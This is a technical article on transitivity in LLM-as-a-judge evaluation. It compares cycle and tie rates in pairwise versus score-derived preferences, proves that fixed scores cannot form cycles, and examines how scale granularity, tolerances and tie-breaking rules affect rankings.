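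*Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) reports few cycles on a narrower task, though it gives no rate. Three newer language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.5, judged which of two licences was more permissive. All three agreed on 3,757 verdicts, and the ranking that best fitted the comparisons contradicted only eight of these. But the models probably agreed on the easier comparisons, and permissiveness is more definite than the helpfulness of an essay or a piece of advice.

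### Turning conflicting verdicts into ties

Recording a tie whenever the two orders give conflicting verdicts replaces many potential cycles with ties, but the ties can be intransitive.

Wang, Song and colleagues used this rule as the baseline for TrustJudge, their method for making judges more consistent. Their questions came from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They defined the non-transitivity ratio as the share of sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one violation:

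$$\text{NTR}_k = \frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $V_k$ is the number of sets with a violation and $n$ is the number of responses. Strict cycles, mixed cases and intransitive ties all count.

TrustJudge's main remedy, likelihood-aware aggregation, uses the judge's probabilities instead of its final verdicts. Suppose the judge compares bread responses B and C. With B first, it gives B a probability of 0.6, C 0.3 and a tie 0.1. With C first, it gives B 0.4, C 0.5 and a tie 0.1. The baseline counts one win each and records a tie. TrustJudge adds the probabilities for each outcome across both orders, which gives B 1.0, C 0.8 and a tie 0.2, so B wins.

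| Judge | Sets of 4: baseline | Sets of 4: TrustJudge | Sets of 5: baseline | Sets of 5: TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The method works largely by removing ties, which Wang, Song and colleagues identify as the source of most violations. Accuracy against human-checked labels also rose, from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of that gain may be automatic, because a tie counts as an error whenever the label is a win for one side, and replacing the tie with even a random guess would sometimes give the correct answer.

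A second version of TrustJudge keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, meaning that the judge model assigns the text a higher probability. This version also reduced violations, but in a direct comparison using four judges, it worked less well than adding probabilities for all but GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The highest rates come from Yu and colleagues' ELSPR, which treats the verdicts as a network. An arrow runs from the loser of each comparison to the winner, or both ways if the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. ELSPR then finds strongly connected components, which are groups where every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The non-transitivity rate is the share of responses in such groups, ignoring groups of fewer than three and groups in which every pair ties.

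With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge and seven responses per question, the rate averaged 67.96% across five sets of AlpacaEval questions. When Yu and colleagues let the judge declare ties itself, the rate rose on all five sets, to an average of about 77%. With the same prompt and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, the rate was 90.7% on one set.

Brocai and Becker (September 2026) found no strict cycles. They tested two sizes each of GPT-5.4, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 as judges on two collections of 200 texts. The judges chose the text that was easier to understand in pairs from CLEAR, a set of school reading passages, and the better student essay in pairs from ASAP 2.0. Conflicting verdicts again became ties. Intransitive ties made up 3.6% to 29.3% of triads, and mixed cases made up at most 4.9%.

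These judges may sometimes produce cycles even though none were found. The reported percentages are consistent with samples of roughly 240 triads per collection, and a sample that size could contain no cycles even if the true rate were 1%. The tie rule also makes cycles harder to find, because all three verdicts must stay the same when the items in each pair are swapped.

### The same verdicts under different measures

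Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. There is no strict cycle, so Gupta and Kumar's measure would be 0%. Xu and colleagues would count one non-transitive case, Brocai and Becker would count one intransitive tie, and TrustJudge would count one violation. ELSPR draws arrows from A to B and from B to C for the ties, and from C back to A for A's win. All three responses therefore belong to one non-transitive component, and the rate is 100%.

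The measures spread out further with more responses. Imagine seven responses in order of quality, where the judge ties each response with its immediate neighbours and always recognizes larger differences. Nothing about this judge is erratic, but the results range from 0% to 100%:

| What the measure counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Triads that are strict cycles | 0% (0 of 35) |
| Triads with any violation | 14% (5 of 35) |
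| Sets of four with any violation | 46% (16 of 35) |
| Sets of five with any violation | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Responses in a non-transitive component | 100% (7 of 7) |

In a separate TrustJudge test, Llama 3.1 70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness individually. On average, 18.3% of sets of three and 44.7% of sets of four contained a violation. The rate is higher for sets of four because each contains four triads, and one triad with a violation is enough to count the whole set.

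A fair comparison of direct and derived preferences therefore needs to use the same responses, tie rule and set size for both. It should also report strict cycles and intransitive ties separately, because combining them into one total can obscure a change in either.

### Non-transitivity and ranking accuracy

Brocai and Becker argue that most of these violations matter little for ranking. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in strength between two responses, and $\sigma$ the logistic function from the model. The log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

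$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

With a difference of 0.1, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is barely surprising and has little effect on the fitted ranking. With a difference of 3, the better response should win about 95% of the time, so a verdict for the worse one is strong evidence of an error. Close pairs cause most violations but provide little information about the overall order.

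Brocai and Becker support the argument with a simulation of judges that all agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs but made errors on different pairs. The more of a judge's errors fell on pairs that were far apart, the worse its ranking was.

Their results for real judges show that the connection can be weak. Accuracy here is the rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

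| Judge | CLEAR: intransitive ties | CLEAR: accuracy | ASAP 2.0: intransitive ties | ASAP 2.0: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.9% | 0.691 | 10.7% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.5% | 0.825 | 13.8% | 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 6.2% | 0.755 | 7.1% | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 4.1% | 0.788 | 3.6% | 0.690 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.2% | 0.676 | 29.3% | 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.8% | 0.830 | 4.9% | 0.735 |

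Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the CLEAR pairs, which explains its many ties. Its ranking was still about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the correlation between non-transitivity and accuracy was −0.608. This was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.174), so Brocai and Becker call non-transitivity a weak guide to choosing a judge. But the correlation is not small, and they acknowledge that 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.897.

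Two other experiments suggest that removing violations does little to improve accuracy. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on data without the comparisons that caused cycles, its non-transitivity rate fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Gupta and Kumar reversed the smallest possible number of verdicts to remove every cycle. Compared with ranking by win rate, this brought the ranking closer to human ratings for one judge, moved it further away for another and made no difference for the other two.

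These results are about whole rankings. Close pairs matter more when an evaluator must choose between the two best responses or when a leaderboard compares models of nearly equal ability. Brocai and Becker expect such cases to become more important as models improve.

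## Why one fixed score per response cannot produce a cycle

In direct comparisons, the judge gives a separate verdict on each pair, so the verdicts can be inconsistent with one another. Preferences derived from pointwise scores all come from the same list of scores. If each response has one fixed score and the higher score always wins, strict cycles, mixed cases and intransitive ties are impossible, however good or bad the judge is.

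### The proof

Suppose that preferences derived from scores did form a cycle. A beats B only if $s(A) > s(B)$, B beats C only if $s(B) > s(C)$, and C beats A only if $s(C) > s(A)$. Together, these give

$$s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A).$$

A preference cycle of any length returns to the response it started from, so that response's score would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

Ties are transitive too, because $s(A) = s(B)$ and $s(B) = s(C)$ imply $s(A) = s(C)$. If A beats B and B ties with C, then $s(A) > s(B) = s(C)$, so A beats C. The derived preferences therefore form a weak order.

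One equation covers all of these cases. Around any loop of responses, the differences in score add up to zero:

$$[s(A) - s(B)] + [s(B) - s(C)] + [s(C) - s(A)] = 0.$$

If a loop consists of wins and ties, with at least one win, then at least one bracket is positive and none is negative, so the sum cannot be zero. Each of the 14 non-transitive patterns among three responses contains such a loop. For example, if A beats C and B ties with both, the loop runs from A to C to B and back to A. The equation therefore rules out both violations that Wang, Song and colleagues define, circular inconsistency and intransitive ties, which they call "inequality inconsistency".

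A response's score can be the number the judge writes down or a number calculated from the judge's score distribution, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible score. Many language models make this distribution available. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that a comparison is transitive whenever it reduces each response's distribution to one number, without reference to the other response, and then compares the two numbers. The number could be the most likely score, the average, the median, or a cautious figure such as the first percentile, which is low if the judge assigns even a 1% probability to a low score.

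Length works in the same way. If someone measures three planks once each and compares the measurements, "longer than" cannot form a cycle, even if the tape measure is faulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the philosopher Donald Davidson used this analogy to argue that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means. Whether people's preferences must be transitive is controversial, but preferences computed from fixed scores must be.

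### Rounding and rescaling

Suppose a judge's average scores for A, B and C are 8.4, 7.6 and 6.3. Rounding them to whole numbers gives 8, 8 and 6, so A and B now tie, but both still beat C.

This is true of any rescaling that never reverses order. Let $f$ be a function for which $x \geq y$ always implies $f(x) \geq f(y)$. If A beats B after rescaling, so that $f(s(A)) > f(s(B))$, then A also beat B before, because $s(A) \leq s(B)$ would imply $f(s(A)) \leq f(s(B))$. Such a rescaling can therefore turn a win into a tie, but it can't reverse a win or break a tie.

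Rescaling scores without changing their order or creating ties leaves the derived preferences unchanged. Dean's economics lecture notes, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, illustrate this with three snacks. Giving Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kats and Lays the values 3, 2 and 1 predicts the same choices as giving them 100, 10 and −100. The choices show that Kit Kats rank above Lays but not by how much. Preferences derived from response scores lose the same information, because a response that scores 8 is preferred to one that scores 7 just as it is to one that scores 1.

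Dean's third set of values, 4, 2 and 3, puts Lays above Kit Kats, reversing their order. It predicts different choices, but they still follow a ranking. Likewise, a judge that mistakenly treats 1 as the best score will reverse the whole ranking without creating a cycle. Whatever formula an evaluator applies to the stored scores, each response still has one number.

One fixed score per response can't produce a cycle, however many values the scale has. On a pass/fail scale, three responses can form 7 of the 13 weak orders (rankings that allow ties): all three tie (one way), one beats the other two, which tie (three ways), or two tie and beat the third (three ways). A third score value makes the other six possible. The remaining 14 patterns of pairwise results are non-transitive, and no scale can produce them.

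### From rankings back to scores

Conversely, every weak order on a finite set of responses can come from scores. For example, the score $w(X)$ can be the number of responses that X beats.

If X beats Y, then X also beats everything that Y beats, because wins are transitive. Counting the win over Y itself, $w(X)$ is at least $w(Y) + 1$. If X and Y tie, each beats everything that the other beats, so $w(X) = w(Y)$. The counts therefore reproduce every win and tie. In the weak order from the bread scores, A beats two responses and B and C beat none, so their scores are 2, 0 and 0.

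Dean sketches a different proof, which adds one response at a time. It sets one response aside, scores the others, and then finds a number that puts the missing response in the right place. If decimals are allowed, there is always a number between two different scores, but a whole-number scale may not have one, as with 7 and 8.

Economists call this kind of result a utility representation theorem, where "utility" is the number attached to each option. *Ordinal measurement* (Fishburn, 1996) gives a version that also covers countably infinite sets, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Counting how many others each response beats no longer works for these sets, because a response might beat infinitely many. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) solves this by giving the $i$-th response a weight of $1/2^i$ and scoring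 each response by the total weight of those it beats, which is never more than 1.

The theorem can fail for larger infinite sets. Aleskerov and colleagues describe an example that goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Suppose accuracy can be any real number and friendliness is either 0 or 1. Accuracy decides first, and friendliness matters only when accuracy is equal. This is a valid ranking, but no single score can represent it. At each level of accuracy, there would have to be a gap between the scores of the friendly and unfriendly versions. These gaps could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions.

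This problem doesn't arise in LLM evaluation because the set of responses being compared is finite. If a judge rates accuracy and friendliness in whole numbers from 1 to 10, the score $10 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{friendliness}$ gives the same ranking as sorting by accuracy and using friendliness to break ties. A one-point lead in accuracy adds 10 to the score, and a lead in friendliness adds at most 9.

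Counting wins also tests whether scores could have produced a set of direct comparisons. An evaluator can count how many others each response beats, derive preferences from the counts, and check them against the original verdicts. The verdicts form a weak order exactly when all of them match, and if any differ, no scoring could have produced them. In the bread cycle, each response beats one other, so the counts are 1, 1 and 1. Equal counts imply three ties, but the judge declared three wins. A new rubric or a finer scale could change the scores but could not make them reproduce the cycle.

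### The premises

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator obtains and uses the scores. It has five premises:

1. Each response has one number. A judge that reads the same response twice may give it two different scores.
2. Every comparison uses that number. Joint scoring can break this premise, as when B gets a 5 next to A and a 7 next to C.
3. All the numbers measure the same thing on one scale. An evaluator might instead compare A with B on accuracy and B with C on friendliness.
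4. Only the sign of the difference decides the outcome. A rule that treats small differences as ties also uses their size.
5. Nobody combines the outcomes by majority afterwards. Several judges can each have a transitive ranking while their majority verdicts form a cycle.

Premise 3 needs explanation, because the proof doesn't depend on what the scores mean. If A's only score were for accuracy and B's only score were for friendliness, comparing them would make no sense, but the result would still be a weak order. Transitivity can fail when the criterion changes between comparisons, because B then has one score for accuracy and another for friendliness, and the evaluator uses both.

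Breaking a premise removes the guarantee but does not always produce a cycle. Direct comparisons involve no scores, yet most of the triads that Gupta and Kumar examined were free of cycles. But if an evaluator finds a cycle among derived preferences, either at least one premise failed or the code that applies the rule contains a mistake.

### Coarse and poor criteria

Xu and colleagues linked their concern about new non-transitivity to the granularity and consistency of the rating criteria. If the five premises hold, converting scores into preferences can't introduce new non-transitivity, in either sense of "new", because the resulting preferences always form a weak order.

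A coarse scale alone therefore does not break transitivity. It produces more ties, but ties are transitive as long as they are exact. Poor criteria do not break transitivity either, because even arbitrary scores from a vague rubric form a ranking.

A judge might apply a strict standard to B and a lenient one to C, perhaps because C is friendlier. That could wrongly put C above B, but it cannot produce a cycle because each response still has one score. A judge whose scores vary between occasions cannot produce a cycle either if the evaluator scores each response once and stores the result. If the evaluator asks for new scores for each comparison, a cycle becomes possible because the same response can have different scores in different comparisons.

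### A random judge can be transitive

This result is arguably trivial, because it holds even when the scores have nothing to do with quality. If a judge rolled a ten-sided die once for each response and stored the result as its score, the derived preferences would be transitive. Yet the better response in a pair would win only 45% of the time, lose 45% of the time and tie 10% of the time. Preferences would also be transitive if the judge gave every response a 7.

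If a judge decided each pairwise comparison by coin flip, 25% of triads would be cyclic on average. Rolling a die once for each response and storing the result as its score would cut that share to zero without making the judge any better at recognizing good responses. Finding fewer cycles in preferences derived from scores than in direct comparisons therefore does not show that scoring is more accurate. If the premises hold, researchers could have predicted the absence of cycles before collecting any data.

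A real judge can be barely more accurate than a roll of the die. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, give a brief explanation and then score responses from 1 to 9. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with the better one labelled. On the chat questions, the judge's most likely scores were 52.4% accurate, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the explanation and using the mean of the score distribution raised accuracy to 82.1%. Both methods give each response one number, so both guarantee transitivity.

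This matters for measures that treat transitivity as a sign of a good judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two such measures. One is a form of the swap test, and the other is the smallest number of preferences that must change to produce a weak order. For the bread cycle that number is one, since reversing any single verdict leaves a ranking. Preferences derived from stored die rolls would score zero, the best possible result, on both measures.

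Transitivity is more informative in direct comparisons, because the judge could have violated it. Dean explains that testing the conditions of a representation theorem is the same as testing the model behind it. So checking whether a judge's direct verdicts form a weak order tests whether the judge behaves as if it gave each response one fixed score, but not whether those scores would be any good.

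The evidence on whether more transitive judges are better is mixed. Wang, Zhang and Choi say transitivity generally indicates a more capable judge, and their comparison of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B supports this. They had both models compare MT-Bench responses directly, with and without reasoning first, and averaged the probabilities over both response orders.

| Judge | Reasoning first | Non-transitive triads | Accuracy |
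|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 4.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 2.3% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o was more accurate and more transitive than Llama. But within each model, reasoning before judging improved accuracy and increased the number of transitivity violations. An evaluator who chose between the two prompts by transitivity alone would have picked the less accurate one for both judges.

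Guaranteed transitivity can also be a limitation. Wang, Zhang and Choi note that a fully general model of preferences must be able to represent non-transitive ones, which a single score per response cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples suggesting that people can have cyclic preferences, although many theorists regard such preferences as irrational. If readers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, any judge with one fixed score per response would disagree with them on at least one of the three pairs.

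## Rating granularity, ties and tie-breaking

Exact ties are transitive, so coarse ratings can't by themselves introduce cycles when evaluators convert them into preferences, although Xu and colleagues suspected they might. But coarse ratings produce many ties, which hide real differences between responses, and some common ways of handling ties do create cycles.

### How often scores tie

Suppose a judge gives response A the score $k$ with probability $p_k$ and response B the same score with probability $q_k$. If the two scores are independent, the chance of a tie is

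$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k q_k.$$

When both responses have the same score probabilities, this becomes $\sum_k p_k^2$, the sum of the squared probabilities.

On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge that gives each score to 10% of responses ties 10% of pairs ($10 \times 0.1^2$). A judge that gives 30% of responses a 7, 50% an 8 and 20% a 9 ties $0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 38\%$ of pairs.

Both judges can give ten different scores, so their nominal granularity is ten. Their effective granularity is the number of scores they actually use, which is ten for the first judge and three for the second. Even three overstates the second judge's granularity, because it gives 8 more often than its other two scores. It ties 38% of pairs, compared with 33% if it used all three equally often.

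Adding points to a scale reduces ties only if the judge uses them. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o explain its assessment of MT-Bench responses and then score them from 1 to 99. On average, it gave each multiple of 5 a probability of 3.6%, but each number next to a multiple of 5 only 0.2%. The 19 multiples of 5 together received about two-thirds of the probability.

Responses to the same prompt also tend to get similar scores, because some prompts are easier to answer well than others. This makes ties more common within a prompt than the judge's overall spread of scores would suggest.

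### A hundred points, twenty scores

Landesberg measured how much ties hurt a judge's ability to pick the best of several responses. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100 at temperature 0, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores that came with the data.

GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores and tied 66.5% of pairs. On about 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score, so the final choice between them was random. The judge picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

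Landesberg's main measure is recovery, which compares the judge's choices with random and perfect ones:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average quality} - \text{random average}}{\text{best possible average} - \text{random average}}.$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, so it captured about a fifth of the possible improvement over picking at random.

The limit of 20 possible scores doesn't explain this many ties. A judge that spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values would give equal scores to 5% of pairs and have a tie for the top score on about 10% of prompts. GPT-5's scores must have bunched together within each prompt. Some of the bunching was reasonable, since three of the four responses came from the same Llama model, two of them under the same instructions. But only 16.1% of pairs were tied in the reference scores, so the judge also missed many differences that appear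 there.

Landesberg calls the coarse scores a major bottleneck, but reports that sorting them into 20 bins changed almost nothing. The binning result is weak evidence about whether finer scores would help, because the judge was already using only about 20 values. In a separate calculation that held the judge's noise fixed, recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. This suggests that the number of levels matters less than how unevenly the judge uses them.

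To find out whether GPT-5 could see the differences that its scores hid, Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. The prompt allowed ties.

| Measure on the same 7,000 pairs | Preferences derived from scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
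| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs with tied scores. In 3,662 of these, the reference favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these 3,662 pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Recovery was higher for both methods because the sample included 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately bad response.

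Direct comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four responses per prompt, in which judges compared all six pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% from scores and 12.3% from comparisons, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, recovery was 79.8% from scores and 68.6% from comparisons. These samples are small, and the GPT-5 result is hard to reconcile with the 21% recovery from its scores in the main test. Still, producing fewer ties does not always make direct comparison better than scoring.

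Evaluators can also reduce ties by scoring each response several times. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the newly broken ties were resolved in favor of the wrong response. Landesberg estimated that rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, would give 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Both methods give each response one stored average, so the derived preferences remain transitive.

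### When a finer scale helps

A language model's score distribution contains more information than the single score the model outputs. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested several ways of turning the distribution into one score, first on a scale from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. The table shows their results on RewardBench when the judge gave no explanation before scoring. Ties count as half right in the accuracy figures.

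| Judge and score used | Ties, 9 points | Ties, 99 points | Accuracy, 9 points | Accuracy, 99 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most likely score | 17% | 20% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o, median | 17% | 9% | 84.6% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o, rounded mean | 16% | 3% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most likely score | 35% | 24% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, median | 29% | 11% | 73.6% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rounded mean | 26% | 7% | 75.0% | 78.5% |

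The finer scale removed most ties between rounded means and improved their accuracy. It helped much less with the most likely score, which a judge normally outputs at temperature 0. Ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores increased slightly, and Llama's fell by about a third without any gain in accuracy.

The preference for multiples of 5 helps to explain the difference. Suppose a judge considers three scores for bread responses B and C:

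| Response | 80 | 85 | 90 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 85 | 86 |
| C | 30% | 60% | 10% | 85 | 84 |

The most likely scores tie, although the judge's probabilities favour B. On a nine-point scale, the same probabilities for scores of 7, 8 and 9 would give means of 8.2 for B and 7.8 for the other response. Both round to 8, so the rounded means would also tie. On the finer scale, the rounded means are 86 and 84, so B wins.

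This suggests that the extra points help by preventing rounding from hiding a preference that is already in the distribution, not by making the judge more discerning. The unrounded mean, which almost never ties, didn't improve with the finer scale. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for GPT-4o and stayed at 79.3% for Llama. When the most likely scores tied on the nine-point scale, the unrounded mean was 72% accurate for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

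The finer scale did make the most likely score more accurate in some other tests. On MT-Bench, Llama's ties fell from 45% to 26% and its accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.1%. When the judges explained their reasoning first, the finer scale raised the accuracy of the most likely score by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points for both models on both datasets.

### Agreement with people on three scales

A study of human ratings appears to favour a shorter scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks. Every rater scored each item three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

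They used the intraclass correlation coefficient to compare each item's average human score with its average model score. The coefficient equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical, and it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
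| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The experiment tested the range of numbers, not how many different scores were available, so its results do not show that coarse scores are better. Raters could give fractions on all three scales and could, for example, distinguish 4.3 from 4.4 on the scale from 0 to 5.

It also measured agreement on scores rather than on rankings. If a judge scores every response one point higher than people do, the intraclass correlation falls but the derived preferences stay the same. A scale could therefore do best on this measure without producing the most accurate preferences.

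The weak result for the 0–10 scale may also be due more to the people than to the models. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on the 0–5 scale (0.904), while the six women were equally consistent on both. Agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751 for the men and from 0.831 to 0.805 for the women.

The best scale also varied by task. Agreement was highest on a 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on a 0–100 scale for STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are in meaning. An evaluator choosing a scale for a new task would have to test it on that task.

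Li and colleagues also checked whether each model gave the same item equivalent scores on different scales. After converting the scores to a common range, they found that agreement across the three scales averaged 0.74 on MT-Bench and was only 0.48 for Mistral 7B. An evaluator who scores some responses out of 5 and others out of 100 therefore can't make the scores comparable just by rescaling.

### Treating close scores as ties

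So far, we have counted two responses as tied only when their scores were equal. Evaluators sometimes also declare a tie when the scores are close, because a small gap might disappear if the judge scored the responses again. This violates one premise of the transitivity guarantee, that the outcome depends only on the sign of the score difference.

Let $\tau$ be the tolerance, the largest gap that still counts as a tie. A beats B if

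$$s(A) - s(B) > \tau,$$

and the two tie if the gap is $\tau$ or less in either direction. Suppose the judge's average scores for accuracy on the bread responses are 4.0 for A, 3.6 for B and 3.2 for C, and the tolerance is 0.5. A ties with B and B ties with C, because each gap is 0.4. But A beats C, because that gap is 0.8. The result is an intransitive tie, even though each response has one fixed score.

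Rounding the scores to whole numbers would not have this effect. A and B would both become 4 and C would become 3, so A and B would tie and both would beat C. But B is as close to C as it is to A, and it ties with A and beats C only because the rounding boundary at 3.5 falls between B and C. A tolerance treats the two gaps alike, but ties are then no longer transitive.

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops standard utility theory's assumption that indifference is transitive, which would require people to notice any difference in utility, however small. Luce instead allowed for a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in utility a person can detect, which can vary along the scale.

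The resulting preferences form a semiorder. Wins are still transitive in a semiorder, but ties need not be. With a fixed tolerance, the proof takes one line. If A beats B and B beats C, then

$$s(A) - s(C) = [s(A) - s(B)] + [s(B) - s(C)] > 2\tau,$$

so A must beat C by more than twice the tolerance.

A tolerance rules out strict cycles, as well as mixed cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A tying with C. It can therefore produce only 19 of the 27 possible combinations of outcomes among three responses: the 13 weak orders and the six intransitive ties.

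The same reasoning applies to direct comparisons. If a judge behaves as though it had a fixed score for each response but could not detect small differences between scores, its verdicts should include intransitive ties but no strict cycles or mixed cases. The judges that Brocai and Becker tested nearly fit this pattern, but a few of their triads were mixed, which fixed scores with a single tolerance could not have produced.

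Four responses allow a stricter test, because a semiorder can't contain either of these patterns:

- A beats B, C beats D, and all other pairs tie. The gaps between A and B and between C and D add up to more than $2\tau$. The gaps between A and D and between C and B have the same sum, so at least one of them must also exceed $\tau$.
- A beats B and C, B beats C, and D ties with all three. The scores of A and C are more than $2\tau$ apart, so D can't be within $\tau$ of both.

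If neither pattern occurs and wins are transitive, there is always some set of scores and a single tolerance that reproduces all the verdicts.

Wins can stop being transitive if the tolerance differs between pairs. Suppose an evaluator ignores score gaps of up to 0.3 between responses of similar length and up to 1.0 between responses of very different lengths. If A and C differ greatly in length but B is similar in length to both, A can beat B and B can beat C while A ties with C. Wins stay transitive as long as the tolerance for A and C is no larger than the other two tolerances combined. Strict cycles remain impossible because every win still goes to the response with the higher score.

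### How breaking ties creates a cycle

An evaluator who needs a winner for every pair has to break the ties. Suppose a second judge ranks the bread responses by friendliness, with C first, then B, then A. The evaluator picks the more accurate response when the accuracy scores differ by more than 0.5, and the friendlier one otherwise.

| Pair | Accuracy gap | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
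| A and C | 0.8 | Accuracy | A |
| C and B | 0.4 | Friendliness | C |
| B and A | 0.4 | Friendliness | B |

A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. This is a strict cycle, even though accuracy and friendliness each rank the responses consistently.

Xu and colleagues warned about this kind of new cycle, which is absent from both sets of scores and comes from the rule that combines them. It can appear even when the scores are perfectly repeatable and the scale is very fine. The second judgement could also be a direct comparison, as when an evaluator scores all the responses and asks the judge to compare only those with close scores. Combining the scores with the judge's direct verdicts can produce a cycle even if those verdicts form a consistent ranking.

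The psychologist Amos Tversky studied the same rule in human decisions and called it a lexicographic semiorder in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). "Lexicographic" means that the second criterion matters only when the first does not decide, as in alphabetical order.

In one of Tversky's examples, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer picks the candidate with the higher IQ if the gap is more than 3 points, and the more experienced candidate otherwise. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 104, 102 and 100, and two, four and six years of experience. The first beats the third on IQ, the third beats the second on experience, and the second beats the first on experience. Tversky noted that the rule is especially appealing when the main criterion is noisy, and an evaluator might add a tolerance to a judge's scores for the same reason.

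Tversky used five gambles to test whether people behave this way. The prizes ranged from $4.00 to $5.00 and the chances of winning from 7/24 to 11/24, with larger prizes having lower chances. Participants saw the chances as coloured sectors of a disc, without numbers, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles had similar chances, and the better chance when the chances differed widely.

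Eight of 18 students showed this pattern in a first session and returned for five more. Six of the eight made intransitive choices even when Tversky counted only the option they chose most often in each pair, and every violation was in the predicted direction. One student described following almost exactly this rule. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

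The pattern was less common when the options were spaced differently. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, six when the differences in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight when the differences between prizes were smaller.

Tversky chose the eight participants because they had already shown the pattern, so the experiment does not measure how common it is. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, add that the finding remained controversial because the statistical analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true preference order. This dispute is about whether people follow the rule, so it doesn't affect an evaluator who programs the rule into a comparison of scores. In that case, whether a cycle appears can be calculated from the scores.

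How often strict cycles appear depends on the tie-breaker. If the tie-breaker is a ranking, every cycle of three begins as an intransitive tie, in which A beats C and B ties with both. It becomes a cycle only if the ranking puts C first, B second and A third, so that B beats A and C beats B. A ranking unrelated to the scores does this one time in six, so an evaluator with intransitive ties in 12% of triads would have strict cycles in about 2%. Flipping a coin for each tie would turn one intransitive tie in four into a cycle, or 3% of triads, and could also create cycles among three responses that all tie.

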